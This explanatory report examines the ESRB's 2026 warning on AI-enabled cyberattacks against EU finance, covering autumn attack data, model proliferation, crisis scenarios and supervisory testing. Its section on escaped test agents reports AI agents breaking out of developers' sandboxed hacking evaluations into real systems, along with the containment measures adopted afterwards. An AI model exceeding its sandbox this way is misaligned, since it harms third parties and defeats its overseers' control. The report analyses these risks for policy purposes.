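### Why small institutions may fall further behind

The ESRB also expects the gap between well and poorly resourced institutions to widen, because part of the cost of defence is fixed and small banks find it harder to hire specialists. In the note, it adds that constantly rising security budgets can take money from a bank's main business, which makes the bank less profitable and may worry its shareholders.

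Cheaper attacks make this worse. In the invented example, a gang that needed €1 million from each successful attack to break even would ignore a firm from which it could take only €100,000. Once the gang needs only €40,000, that firm becomes a worthwhile target. A small institution then faces more attackers without having more money for defence.

A bank can reduce its security costs by buying a service that spreads fixed costs over many customers. The bank then depends on another shared supplier, but this is often still the better choice if it can't hire its own specialists.

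Nobody has yet shown that small European institutions fared worse than large ones in the autumn. To show this, authorities would have to compare the number of attacks and the losses in each group, and the public warnings do not give these figures by institution size.

### What the agencies saw

Much of the autumn's activity involved "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model work through an attack, from exploring a network to copying its data. Their makers designed them for authorised security testing. The best known, ARTEX, is open source and came out in July 2026. Attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting on the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's warnings. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

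The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October. According to an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) cites Politico's reporting that investigators at CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, identified the tool as ARTEX.

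The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. Its spokesperson told reporters that it had taken several applications offline as a precaution (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*), which may have caused some of the disruption. A bank could not go without its payment systems for as long as the Commission went without some of its staff services.

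On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found that the AI frameworks used in these attacks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The frameworks are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, though later versions may be built for stealth.

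This is only partly reassuring for banks because, as Walker reported, most of those the ECB supervises have cyber and technology weaknesses. The NCSC's figures also include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they might miss a skilled group that used a stronger model quietly. The attacks it knows about are therefore probably easier to stop than the average attack.

The FBI followed on 5 December with a public warning that attackers had used AI in campaigns against organisations worldwide since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not name victims or give the number of incidents. Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner also notes that officials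 attributed most of the large American technology outages of the preceding weeks to technical problems.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 reports a day, at least about eight times the spring rate. The PHP flaws described earlier cannot explain the increase, because the first known attempts to exploit them came on 17 October.

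Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count covers all unauthorised access. It may also count the same incident more than once, for instance if a supplier's customers each reported it. Even so, the increase is too large to be normal variation. It is the strongest numerical evidence of a change in the autumn, though it does not show how much of the change AI caused.

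### What happened to European banks

The ECB said on 16 November that no cyber incident had become systemic in euro area banking, according to EconoTimes. The statement does not cover insurers, crypto firms or payment systems, though a systemic stoppage in payments would also have affected the banks.

The European data contain little information about smaller attacks in the autumn. The ECB's breakdown of the causes of major incidents stops at the end of September. The NCSC dates the rise in Britain from that month, so the breakdown covers at most the beginning of that period.

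For attacks in general, the ECB used the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The ECB's economists give several reasons for caution:

- The database excludes many ransomware attacks for money.
- Its managers broadened the rules for inclusion in February 2023, which may explain part of the increase since then.
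- Recent attacks often enter the database late, and the ECB retrieved its copy on 10 November.

The first gap matters most for this question because criminals seeking money are the most likely to take advantage of cheap attacks, and the database misses many of their attacks. The incident reports that banks must file under DORA would be better evidence once they cover the last quarter of 2026. Until then, the available evidence shows that the system kept working, but not whether attacks on individual European banks increased.

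### How capable models spread

The ESRB expected models with cyber skills to become more widely available, and they soon did. Chinese models matched Anthropic's Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release, according to the ECB study. Only the most advanced models could do the harder tests. The ECB's economists found that Chinese models tend to catch up with American ones within months and generally cost much less, and that users can often download and modify them. European models have improved more slowly.

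Restricting access to Mythos therefore gave defenders about four months on easier tasks and longer on harder ones. The capabilities spread faster than Anthropic had expected in June, but the simpler tests don't show that any rival has matched Mythos overall.

According to the NCSC, attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. These resellers let people the developer has never vetted use a model through somebody else's account.

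Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it less useful to attackers. The model came out on 23 October. The removal cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% scored by its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

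| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without it | 81% |

The model gained 48 points on its predecessor without the material and would have gained 57.5 with it, so removing it eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement. This supports the idea that hacking skill comes largely from general ability in code and reasoning. If so, developers can't remove much of it by leaving out one subject.

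Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so some users may be able to restore part of what Moonshot removed.

The attack software has been just as hard to withdraw. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reported a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, whom the publicity may have attracted, but the removal clearly did not stop people from installing copies.

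### AI agents that escaped from tests

The ESRB's July documents describe human attackers: criminals, states and groups connected with them. The ESRB does not discuss AI agents that escape a developer's test and break into someone else's systems. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed such incidents.

Developers test whether a new model can break into computers by giving it practice computers to attack. If the barrier around the test has a gap, the model may go on to attack real systems outside. A bank hit in this way would probably not face a ransom demand, and the developer could stop the agent and provide a record of what it did. But the agent might be running a stronger model than any criminal can obtain, and threats of arrest or sanctions would not deter it.

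OpenAI has tightened its controls. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure excludes the time a person or monitoring system takes to notice a problem.

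Responsibility for such tests in Europe is uncertain. DORA's oversight of critical suppliers does not yet reach Anthropic or OpenAI. In the note, the ESRB suggests that enforcing the AI Act could address some of its concerns. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to the same Reuters report, which cites Bloomberg. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act would not apply to the tests in which these escapes happen.

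### What defenders gained

AI also helped defenders find and fix large numbers of flaws. Microsoft's record updates were one example, and Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave another on 3 November. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The number of fixes does not show how much safer users are, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or how many of the repaired ones attackers would have found.

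Machine-checked proofs give stronger assurance than tests, which show only that a program works with the inputs somebody tried. A proof covers every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step of the argument. Such proofs used to take experts years. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open source libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V processors. The proof shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, other kinds of fault, or programs that do more than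 one thing at a time.

This is probably the best evidence so far for the ESRB's view that defenders will gain more in the long run. After a bank patches one flaw, an attacker with a better model may find another, but a proof that rules out a whole type of flaw protects against that type however good the attacker's model is.

The proofs would not have stopped many of the autumn's attacks, though. The NCSC's examples of what AI agents can find in minutes include forgotten access keys and unprotected programming interfaces. Even an error-free library can give an attacker access if an employee has published the key. A bank also uses far more software than 123 libraries, and much of the source code is secret, so only the supplier could prove anything about it.

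Simpler measures would help more against the weaknesses that attackers used in the autumn. A bank can run the same kind of framework against its own systems, as the makers intended, and fix the weaknesses it finds. Its monitoring staff have a good chance of noticing a conspicuous intruder if they are watching the right systems.

### Which parts of the forecast have held

The ESRB was right that AI would make attacks cheaper and open them to more people. The NCSC saw the rise in attacks begin only about two months after the warning. The ESRB was also right that capable models would spread, although most of the evidence for this concerns simpler tasks.

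The evidence from autumn 2026 gives much less support to the ESRB's claims about newly discovered flaws. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the rise in discoveries, but three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. The two statements are compatible because attackers were using AI to find familiar weaknesses more quickly. The NCSC wrote that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. The ESRB's more alarming idea, that frontier models would let many attackers find and use zero-days, remains unconfirmed.

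The evidence also can't show whether attackers have the "decisive" advantage that the ESRB describes in the note. That depends on how many attacks succeed and how much damage they do. If attackers go from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate to 10,000 attempts with clumsier tools and a 0.1% success rate, they still break into ten organisations. An agency would rightly report a marked rise in attacks, although the number of victims had not changed. The Japanese figures suggest that the number of victims rose in Japan, but there is no comparable count for European banks.

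It is too early to judge the long-term forecast. The ESRB expected defensive benefits to arrive over the next few years, and only five months have passed since its warning. Attackers may also do more damage once cheap models can pass the harder tests. In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The autumn attacks mostly involved tools less capable than the best models, so they give only a limited idea of how banks would cope with attacks that used the best models.

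## Three ESRB scenarios: from single losses to a financial crisis

The attacks of autumn 2026 interrupted services, but the financial system kept working. In an appendix to its July note, the ESRB describes three hypothetical scenarios in which AI-assisted attacks do more harm. Only one ends in a systemic crisis. The note says little about the steps that lead from computer failures to financial ones, most of which the ESRB had worked out in earlier reports.

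### The four stages of a cyber crisis

The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020), written by a group that the board set up in 2017, divides a cyber crisis into four stages. Ros (2020) describes the model in a separate ESRB paper.

- Context: the attackers, their aims, the weaknesses they can use and the defences they face.
- Shock: the immediate damage, such as a bank losing its account records and having to stop payments.
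- Amplification: the spread of the damage to other institutions and markets.
- Systemic event: the point at which the financial system can no longer absorb the damage.

The ESRB names three features that set cyber incidents apart from other operational failures: speed, scale and intent. The NotPetya attack of 2017 disabled the network of a large Ukrainian bank in less than a minute. WannaCry, which locked files for ransom, infected about 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries within days. And some attackers want to cause as much disruption as possible.

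Intent matters because a crisis needs several things to go wrong at once. Suppose a payment outage, a market panic and a wave of false rumours each occur independently on 1% of days. All three then coincide on one day in a million. An attacker who can cause the outage and spread the rumours only has to wait for a market panic, which comes every 100 days on average.

Damage spreads through three channels, which the ESRB calls operational, financial and confidence. In one of its 2020 examples, which shows all three, a faulty update accidentally corrupts the payment data of a large bank. The bank can't settle with other banks, and small firms lose revenue because they can't use their accounts. Investors demand higher interest from the bank and its domestic competitors, because foreign lenders can't tell which banks are sound. False reports of an attack spread on social media, and customers of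 unaffected banks start withdrawing their money.

The turning point comes when banks become unwilling, rather than just unable, to lend to one another. Banks that trust each other can agree on temporary arrangements while their computers are down and settle later. These arrangements break down if each bank expects the other to suffer large losses. Repairing the computers may not end the crisis at that point, because the banks still don't want to lend.

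The ESRB sees the greatest danger in shocks that destroy, encrypt or alter data that record value, such as account balances. Without those data, nobody can be sure who owns what, whereas a theft leaves a known loss.

### How stuck payments cause a shortage of cash

In this invented example, ten banks each send €1 billion to every other bank each day. Each bank therefore pays out €9 billion and receives €9 billion. It holds €2 billion in reserve.

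An attack leaves one bank able to receive payments but not send them. Each of the other nine pays out €9 billion a day but receives only €8 billion. Their reserves cover the difference for two days, and they run short on the third. If the attack hits three banks, the other seven receive only €6 billion each and run short on the first day.

The €21 billion that the seven healthy banks are missing is still in the banking system, at the three damaged banks. The healthy banks could balance their payments by sending nothing to the damaged banks, but the damaged banks' customers would then receive no wages or other transfers. The central bank could also lend the healthy banks what they lack until the damaged ones can pay again.

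The damaged banks may be harder to help. In another of its 2020 examples, the ESRB describes a bank whose account data attackers have wiped. It points out that central banks provide emergency loans on the assumption that the borrower is solvent and the disruption is temporary. The bank must also pledge assets as security, which is difficult if the attackers have disabled the systems it uses to do so.

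The bank may also owe money to a central counterparty, which stands between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and guarantees their trades. A central counterparty asks its members for cash to cover possible losses. If the damaged bank can't send the cash, the central counterparty may have to treat it as in default, which would turn an operational failure into a financial one.

### What the ESRB added in 2022

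The ESRB's *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022) proposes that authorities set a "tolerance for disruption", a threshold that the 2020 model lacked. This is the most disruption to an important economic function that the system could withstand without a threat to financial stability, and it marks the boundary between amplification and a systemic event. Authorities could measure it by the length of an outage, the volume of missing payments, the number of customers affected or the accuracy of the data. The ESRB later built on this work in its "systemic impact tolerance objective", according to Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience*.

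International standards already set a related recovery target for financial market infrastructure. If a disruption stops its critical operations, they should resume within two hours, and it should still settle all of that day's transactions by the end of the day. Missing this target doesn't by itself mean that a crisis has begun.

In the 2022 report, the ESRB also explains that the usual protections against financial crises may fail because capital and liquidity rules assume that computers work. A bank with €10 billion in cash is safe from an ordinary cash shortage, but the money is of little use if the bank can't send it.

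The ESRB therefore proposes stress tests of operations as well as finances. Authorities would decide how much disruption is tolerable, test how long important services would be down in a severe but plausible attack, and then use the result in a financial stress test. They would also map the links between financial institutions and technology suppliers to find those whose failure would do the most harm.

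The report also lists uncoordinated responses by authorities as an amplifier, because one authority's measures can undermine another's and damage confidence further. The ESRB recommended an EU coordination framework to prevent this.

### How the ESRB wants readers to use the scenarios

The ESRB does not say how likely the three scenarios in the July note are. It calls them simplified and exploratory examples, and writes that they are neither predictions nor a complete list. More than one could happen at the same time.

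The ESRB presents its three scenarios in order of severity but writes that they are not an authoritative "ladder of escalation", in which one leads to the next. Each scenario starts from a different assumption about who has frontier AI models: criminals who buy weaker versions illegally, a few powerful states, or one hostile state that later leaks its copy.

All three scenarios assume that EU financial institutions or authorities lack proper access to frontier models. This was nearly true in June 2026, but the EU's cybersecurity agency and some European companies have since gained access. The ESRB doesn't include a version in which European defenders have these models, so readers can't tell from the scenarios how much proper access would help.

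### Criminals attack smaller institutions

In the mildest scenario, the attackers are organised criminals and state-linked groups that want money. They steal assets, order large transfers or demand ransoms. They target small and medium-sized banks, crypto firms and other non-bank financial companies because these have weak security and hold assets that are easy to move.

Limited versions of frontier models are sold on the dark web, though some may be ordinary models falsely labelled. The EU has no coordinated response. Financial authorities publish guidance, and some private institutions try unauthorised models with little success.

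The attacks hit one institution at a time. Most banks lose little, but one enters resolution, the procedure in which authorities take charge of a failing bank. Other financial companies absorb most of their losses. Crypto firms suffer the worst damage, and some go bankrupt after attackers steal or erase their data.

Customers of smaller banks then move their deposits and investments to larger banks, because they fear their own bank could be next. Money also leaves European non-bank firms for competitors abroad. Rating agencies downgrade smaller banks, which raises the banks' borrowing costs and drives more money away.

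In terms of the 2020 model, the shock consists of many separate losses, and falling confidence is the main thing that amplifies it. The scenario does not become a systemic event because customers still trust the large banks, so most of the money stays in the banking system. A wider crisis would require customers to doubt the large banks too, or to leave the small ones so quickly that many failed together.

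This fits the ESRB's 2020 view that attackers who only want money are less likely to cause a systemic crisis. The ESRB found it hard to imagine fraudulent transfers large enough to threaten financial stability. But the scenario could still leave the system more fragile, because as deposits move to a few large banks, a later attack on one of them would affect more people.

The scenario's weakest assumption may be that rating agencies would downgrade smaller banks as a group even though most have lost little. The ESRB reported in 2022 that the agencies had begun to include cyber risk in their models, but that doesn't mean they would ignore the differences between well-defended and badly defended small banks.

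### States spy on large banks and authorities

In the second scenario, a few powerful states keep control of the strongest models. Their intelligence services want information and a lasting strategic advantage, so they try to remain unnoticed. They target large EU banks, central banks and supervisors.

Within three months, the spies have several hidden points of entry in most large banks and financial authorities. The banks see oddities in their systems but mostly dismiss them as noise. The ECB and several national central banks notice more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has broken in.

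Payments continue as normal while confidential plans and commercial data flow to institutions outside the EU. Foreign competitors can then anticipate what European banks will offer in a negotiation or a tender. European banks earn less and gradually lose market share. If the theft of personal data becomes known, customers may also lose trust in the banks.

The shock in this scenario is a loss of confidentiality. Records stay accurate and available, so it is not among the shocks that the ESRB considered most dangerous in 2020. Competition amplifies the shock over years. The harm may be large, but the financial system keeps providing its services, so the scenario never reaches the last stage.

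The scenario assumes that intelligence services would pass what they steal to private companies and that the companies could profit from it. It would also be hard to tell whether the scenario was happening, since successful spying looks like normal business from the outside. A European bank that lost a contract would have trouble proving that stolen information was the reason.

The greater danger is that the spies could turn to sabotage. In the 2020 example of the bank with wiped account data, the attackers spend months inside the bank unnoticed, copying confidential information and sabotaging the backups, before they delete the balances. Until then, a supervisor would see much the same thing as in the spying scenario.

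### A state attacks payment and settlement systems

In the third scenario, a hostile state wants to disrupt the EU's financial system and destroy public confidence in it. The state targets payment, clearing and settlement systems and the most important financial institutions. The ESRB first describes such attackers as having second-tier cyber capabilities and then calls the state "highly capable", perhaps because the AI model makes up for the state's weaker capabilities.

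The attack develops in several steps:

1. The state obtains a fully working frontier model. Intelligence agencies learn of this but wrongly expect it to attack mainly military, energy and water targets.
2. The state uses the model to find flaws and establish hidden access in financial market infrastructure. It also prepares a campaign of false and misleading information.
3. Some operators detect attempts to break in but miss the more sophisticated ones. The EU has no comparable model and no common system for sharing the signs of such attacks.
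4. The state can no longer hide its use of the model and fears that the model will leak. It attacks early, with whatever access it has, and starts the information campaign.
5. It leaks the model to criminals and activists, who add attacks of their own.

The backup arrangements can't absorb so many failures at once, so key financial services stop or break down. The ESRB calls the result systemic, with severe damage in the short and long term.

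The note goes almost directly from disrupted services to this result. It doesn't say how long payments stop, which banks run short of cash or when banks refuse to lend to each other. The 2020 report supplies a plausible path, in which payments get stuck, banks miss payments they owe, and customers and lenders stop believing the problem is temporary. The information campaign is meant to cause that loss of confidence. With working backups and credible official statements, the same attack might cause severe but brief disruption without a financial crisis.

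The attack succeeds only because intelligence agencies misjudge the target, operators miss the intruders, and backups fail at several infrastructures at once. This makes the scenario useful for finding weak points, but it gives no reason to expect them all to fail together. The ESRB concluded in 2020 that a systemic event would need a severe shock, several amplifiers at once and a lack of effective protection.

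The July note doesn't sort its scenarios into the 2020 stages, but they fit as follows:

| Stage | Attacks on smaller institutions | Spying on large institutions | Attack on core infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Criminals want money and buy weaker models illegally | A few states want information and control the best models | A state wants disruption and has a working model |
| Shock | Theft, ransom demands and lost data at separate firms | Secret copying of data | Failures in payments, clearing and settlement |
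| Amplification | Deposits leave small banks, whose borrowing costs rise | Foreign competitors gain an advantage over years | False information spreads and others join the attack |
| Systemic event | No | No | Yes |

### Why past incidents stayed local

No cyber incident had impaired financial stability when the ESRB published its 2022 report, and euro area banking had still not had a systemic one by mid-November 2026. The ESRB's July note emphasises that successful attacks are rare and costly, and the cases in the 2020 report suggest two more reasons for the absence of a systemic incident.

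Many attackers only wanted money. In 2018 criminals broke into Cosmos Bank in India and withdrew about $11 million through 14,000 transactions in 28 countries within two hours. They stole about $2 million more by electronic transfer. The ESRB notes that they had penetrated the bank deeply enough to do much more damage if they had wanted to.

The other is luck. WannaCry stopped spreading after a security researcher found an off switch in its code. NotPetya hit Ukraine's central bank, several other Ukrainian banks and the shipping company Maersk. Maersk had 15% to 20% of its market, and it seems to have recovered its data only because one server happened to be offline. The ESRB thought that permanently losing all the data could have had systemic effects on the world economy.

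Accidents also show that banks can survive a serious interruption. The ESRB describes an unnamed European bank whose storage system failed. The bank switched to its backups, found that they were out of date and halted all its operations until it had corrected the records. This took less than 48 hours, and no wider crisis followed. A scenario in which one bank's outage sets off a panic therefore needs something more, such as a longer stoppage or doubt about whether the records can be restored.

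Recorded losses have been small compared with the size of the financial sector. Financial firms lost over $12 billion to more than 20,000 cyberattacks over two decades, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in SecurityWeek's *IMF: Financial Firms Lost $12 Billion to Cyberattacks in Two Decades*. That averages about $600,000 per attack, but a few attacks cost far more. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) puts the size of extreme losses across all industries at $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 level.

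Models give much higher figures. In the 2022 report, the ESRB cites a 2018 simulation by Antoine Bouveret in which cyber losses at financial institutions worldwide exceed $147 billion, or 14% of their net income, in the worst 5% of outcomes. If attacks are twice as frequent as at their past peak, the figure rises to $352 billion, or 34%. The ESRB warns that such estimates are very uncertain.

Even the higher figure is about a third of the sector's income. Losses would be uneven, so an individual bank could still fail, but direct losses of this size would probably not bring down the whole system. That supports the ESRB's emphasis on confidence.

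### Whether customers flee after a cyberattack

In its April 2024 stability report, the IMF found "modest and somewhat persistent" deposit outflows from smaller US banks after a cyberattack. It knew of no significant bank run caused by one.

The Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) summarises two further studies. Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas link cyberattacks on small banks to deposit outflows. Kotidis and Schreft examine a real attack and find that trouble at a bank's technology supplier can disrupt payments and leave banks short of cash. The Banco de España adds that customers may move to banks they believe are safer, even when those banks are not.

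This evidence supports the first part of the ESRB's scenario about smaller institutions. Suppose a bank has €1 billion in deposits and €150 million in cash and other assets it can sell quickly. If customers withdraw 3% of deposits, the bank pays out €30 million and has €120 million left. Withdrawals would have to reach 15% of deposits to use up the full €150 million. But if the €30 million doesn't return and the bank has to borrow it at an interest rate two percentage points higher than it paid on the deposits, its costs rise by €600,000 a year. Repeated attacks could therefore weaken small banks gradually without causing a run.

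The research is less informative about the ESRB's most severe scenario because it mostly covers attacks on single banks or one supplier, after which customers could see that other banks were working normally. People might act differently if several large banks stopped operating at once and nobody knew which records were intact. The attacks also may not have caused all of the outflows associated with them, because attackers may choose banks that already have problems.

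A cyberattack that provokes a bank run can also stop customers from withdrawing their money. In the ESRB's 2020 example of the bank with wiped account data, customers rush to withdraw cash, but most attempts fail because the bank can't check their balances. The first visible run might therefore happen at banks whose systems still work, and the damaged bank could face its own run when it reopens.

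The ESRB's July note lists moving money to apparently safer places among the "irrational responses" to repeated disruptions, but it can be sensible for an individual customer. Someone who needs to pay rent tomorrow has good reason to move money out of a bank that may be offline, even if the bank is solvent. Assurances about the bank's capital are therefore less effective at stopping such outflows.

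### How the IMF and the Banco de España see the risk

Two months before the ESRB's warning, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) described a similar path to a crisis. If attacks hit many institutions at once, confidence could fall, payments could stop and banks could run short of cash. Institutions might then have to sell assets quickly. Such fire sales push down prices and cause losses at other institutions that hold the same assets, even if they weren't attacked. The ESRB's three scenarios don't include fire sales.

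The IMF also says the danger is lower for now because the strongest AI models are not widely available and because specialised financial software with secret code is harder to attack than open source software. It expects both protections to weaken quickly. The second was always partial, because banks run their specialised programs on the same operating systems and cloud services as everyone else.

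IMF staff developed the argument in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). They are less concerned about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones that hit many users of the same technology at once. They also warn that deepfakes and false market news could increase price swings when markets are already under stress. This gives some support to the role of disinformation in the ESRB's most severe scenario.

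Adrian and colleagues argue that operational problems can reach core markets, citing a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the system through which euro area banks settle payments. Neither failure led to a financial crisis, which shows that a stoppage can end before confidence breaks down.

The Banco de España was calmer than the ESRB. In spring 2026 it found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos and advised against alarmist interpretations. It considered isolated incidents unlikely to matter much for financial stability. Attacks would cause a systemic episode only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a supplier that many of them use.

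Of the ESRB's three scenarios, only the attack on core infrastructure could meet all these conditions, though the ESRB doesn't say how long the disruption lasts. In the criminal scenario, many institutions are attacked, but most banks suffer only minor losses. In the espionage scenario, spies remain inside many large banks for a long time but don't interrupt services.

The two assessments conflict less than their tone suggests. The Banco de España was judging the immediate threat at a time when, in its view, nobody had fully verified what Mythos could do. The ESRB was warning about what might happen as such models spread. The Banco de España is also not a complete outsider to the ESRB, since national central banks hold most of the votes on its board.

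The Banco de España also describes a danger missing from the ESRB's scenarios. Repeated attacks on companies outside finance could leave some of them unable to repay their loans. Banks would then lose money even if their own computers were never attacked, and have less capital to absorb the next shock.

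## What the warning asks of EU authorities

In the ESRB's most severe scenario, intelligence agencies guard the wrong targets and the EU has no common way to share signs of an attack. The ESRB gives its advice on preventing such failures in four paragraphs under the heading "Implications" in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026). It mostly wants authorities to make better use of tests, crisis plans and laws that the EU already has, and it leaves them to decide how.

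### Who should do what

| Who | What the ESRB asks |
|---|---|
| Public and private operators of payment, settlement and other market infrastructure | Thoroughly review and update their cybersecurity frameworks with frontier AI models in mind |
| Authorities that supervise or oversee these systems | Adopt measures to ensure that the systems have adequate protection |
| Authorities and private financial institutions | Cooperate whenever this is necessary to make the financial system more secure and resilient |
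| All relevant authorities | Reflect the ESRB's concerns in their supervision, oversight and policy, and take into account that frontier models amplify the speed, scale and malicious intent of attacks |
| Authorities that apply DORA | Be aware of the gaps between jurisdictions, between attackers and defenders, and between rich and poor institutions, and consider cooperation and sector-wide coordination alongside existing tests |
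| Financial authorities | Ensure that the boards of private institutions are fully committed, that it is clear who is accountable, and that institutions plan timely responses and invest in them |
| The ESRB itself | Monitor frontier models, reassess the risk every quarter, and consider whether risk assessments, tests, supervisory expectations and scenarios need to change |

Only two of the requests to authorities specify a result: that payment and settlement systems are adequately protected, and that boards take the matter seriously. Most of the others are requests to be aware of something, reflect it or consider it. For example, a supervisor could meet the request to consider sector-wide coordination by discussing it at one meeting and rejecting it.

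The request about boards makes sense because someone senior has to weigh the risk of patching too fast against the risk of patching too slowly. A technical team can't decide alone how many hours of payment outages a bank should accept. DORA already makes an institution's management responsible for its technology risk, so supervisors can act on this request without a new law.

The ESRB also wants the EU and its member states to have adequate access to new frontier models, but doesn't say which authority should arrange it. In a recital, it says all its members should consider how the models affect the resilience of financial institutions, both when supervising individual institutions and when making policy for the whole system.

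The ESRB asks nothing of AI developers, software makers or open source maintainers, although it writes that an effective response needs all of them. Its founding law lets it address warnings only to public authorities. It could still have asked the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for AI developers, to deal with these companies.

### No deadline and no measure of success

The ESRB sets no deadlines for its requests. The only deadline in the text is 31 October 2026, which the ECB had set for significant institutions' action plans. The ESRB cites it as an example of what authorities are doing.

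The ESRB also gives no numerical measure for judging the result. A supervisor could reflect the ESRB's concerns in its work either by adding a question about frontier AI to its yearly questionnaire or by making every bank rehearse an emergency patch of its payment system and measuring how long it takes. Only the rehearsal would show the supervisor whether its banks could react in time.

In the accompanying note, the ESRB refers twice to "policy options" but lists none. It comes closest when it suggests extending existing industry initiatives to frontier models and points to the AI Act as a way to address some of its concerns.

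The General Board's quarterly reassessment is the only regular check the ESRB has promised. The board can judge how dangerous the models have become, but without a target it will struggle to tell whether authorities have done enough.

### How authorities test banks' defences

The ESRB names four kinds of test that authorities already use:

- TIBER (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming) is a framework for threat-led testing that the ECB and the EU's national central banks published in 2018. Researchers first work out who might attack the institution and how. The testers, or "red team", then imitate that attack, and only a few employees know about it.
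- TLPT (threat-led penetration testing) is the version in DORA. Institutions that the authorities select must do it at least every three years.
- ART (advanced red teaming) is a more flexible form of the same exercise.
- CyRST (cyber resilience stress testing) starts from the assumption that the attackers have succeeded, and checks how the institution would recover. The ECB put 109 banks through such a test in 2024.

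Red-team tests show whether attackers could get in and whether anyone would notice. The stress test matters more for a bank that can't patch in time, because such a bank has to assume some attacks will succeed.

One threat-led test every three years is infrequent given how fast the models are improving. If authorities spread the tests evenly, the average institution's latest test is 18 months old. The length of cyber task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's February estimate, and at that rate it grows about 14-fold in 18 months (2^(18 ÷ 4.7)). By December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, only about 22% of the institutions (8 ÷ 36) would have been tested since the announcement. Authorities can demand more frequent tests under DORA, but the ESRB doesn't ask them to.

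The testers also need frontier models, because a red team without one can't show how a bank would cope with attackers who have one. The ESRB lists testing with these models among the areas where resilience is weakening, but it doesn't ask authorities to require such testing.

Authorities mostly select large or otherwise important institutions for threat-led tests, but the ESRB expects small institutions to fall furthest behind and warns that the "weakest link" may affect the stability of the system. Sector-wide coordination could help. If testers find a flaw in a payment product at a large bank, the authorities could tell every small bank that uses the product. DORA also allows several institutions to test a shared supplier together. But a list of unrepaired flaws becomes more dangerous with each organisation that receives it, and a bank may not want its competitors to learn how its test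 went.

### How authorities coordinate in a crisis

If an attack stops payments in several countries, the authorities need to know quickly whether they are dealing with one event or several. They also have to agree on what to tell the public, because people may not trust either message if one central bank says payments will resume within hours and another tells them to keep cash at home.

The pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF) covers major cross-border cyber incidents, and threats of such incidents, that could have a systemic impact on EU finance. The ESRB called for it in Recommendation ESRB/2021/17 of December 2021, asking the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to develop it with the ECB, national authorities and the ESRB itself. In the July warning, the ESRB calls the framework a "valuable and operational platform" for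 exchanging information and coordinating.

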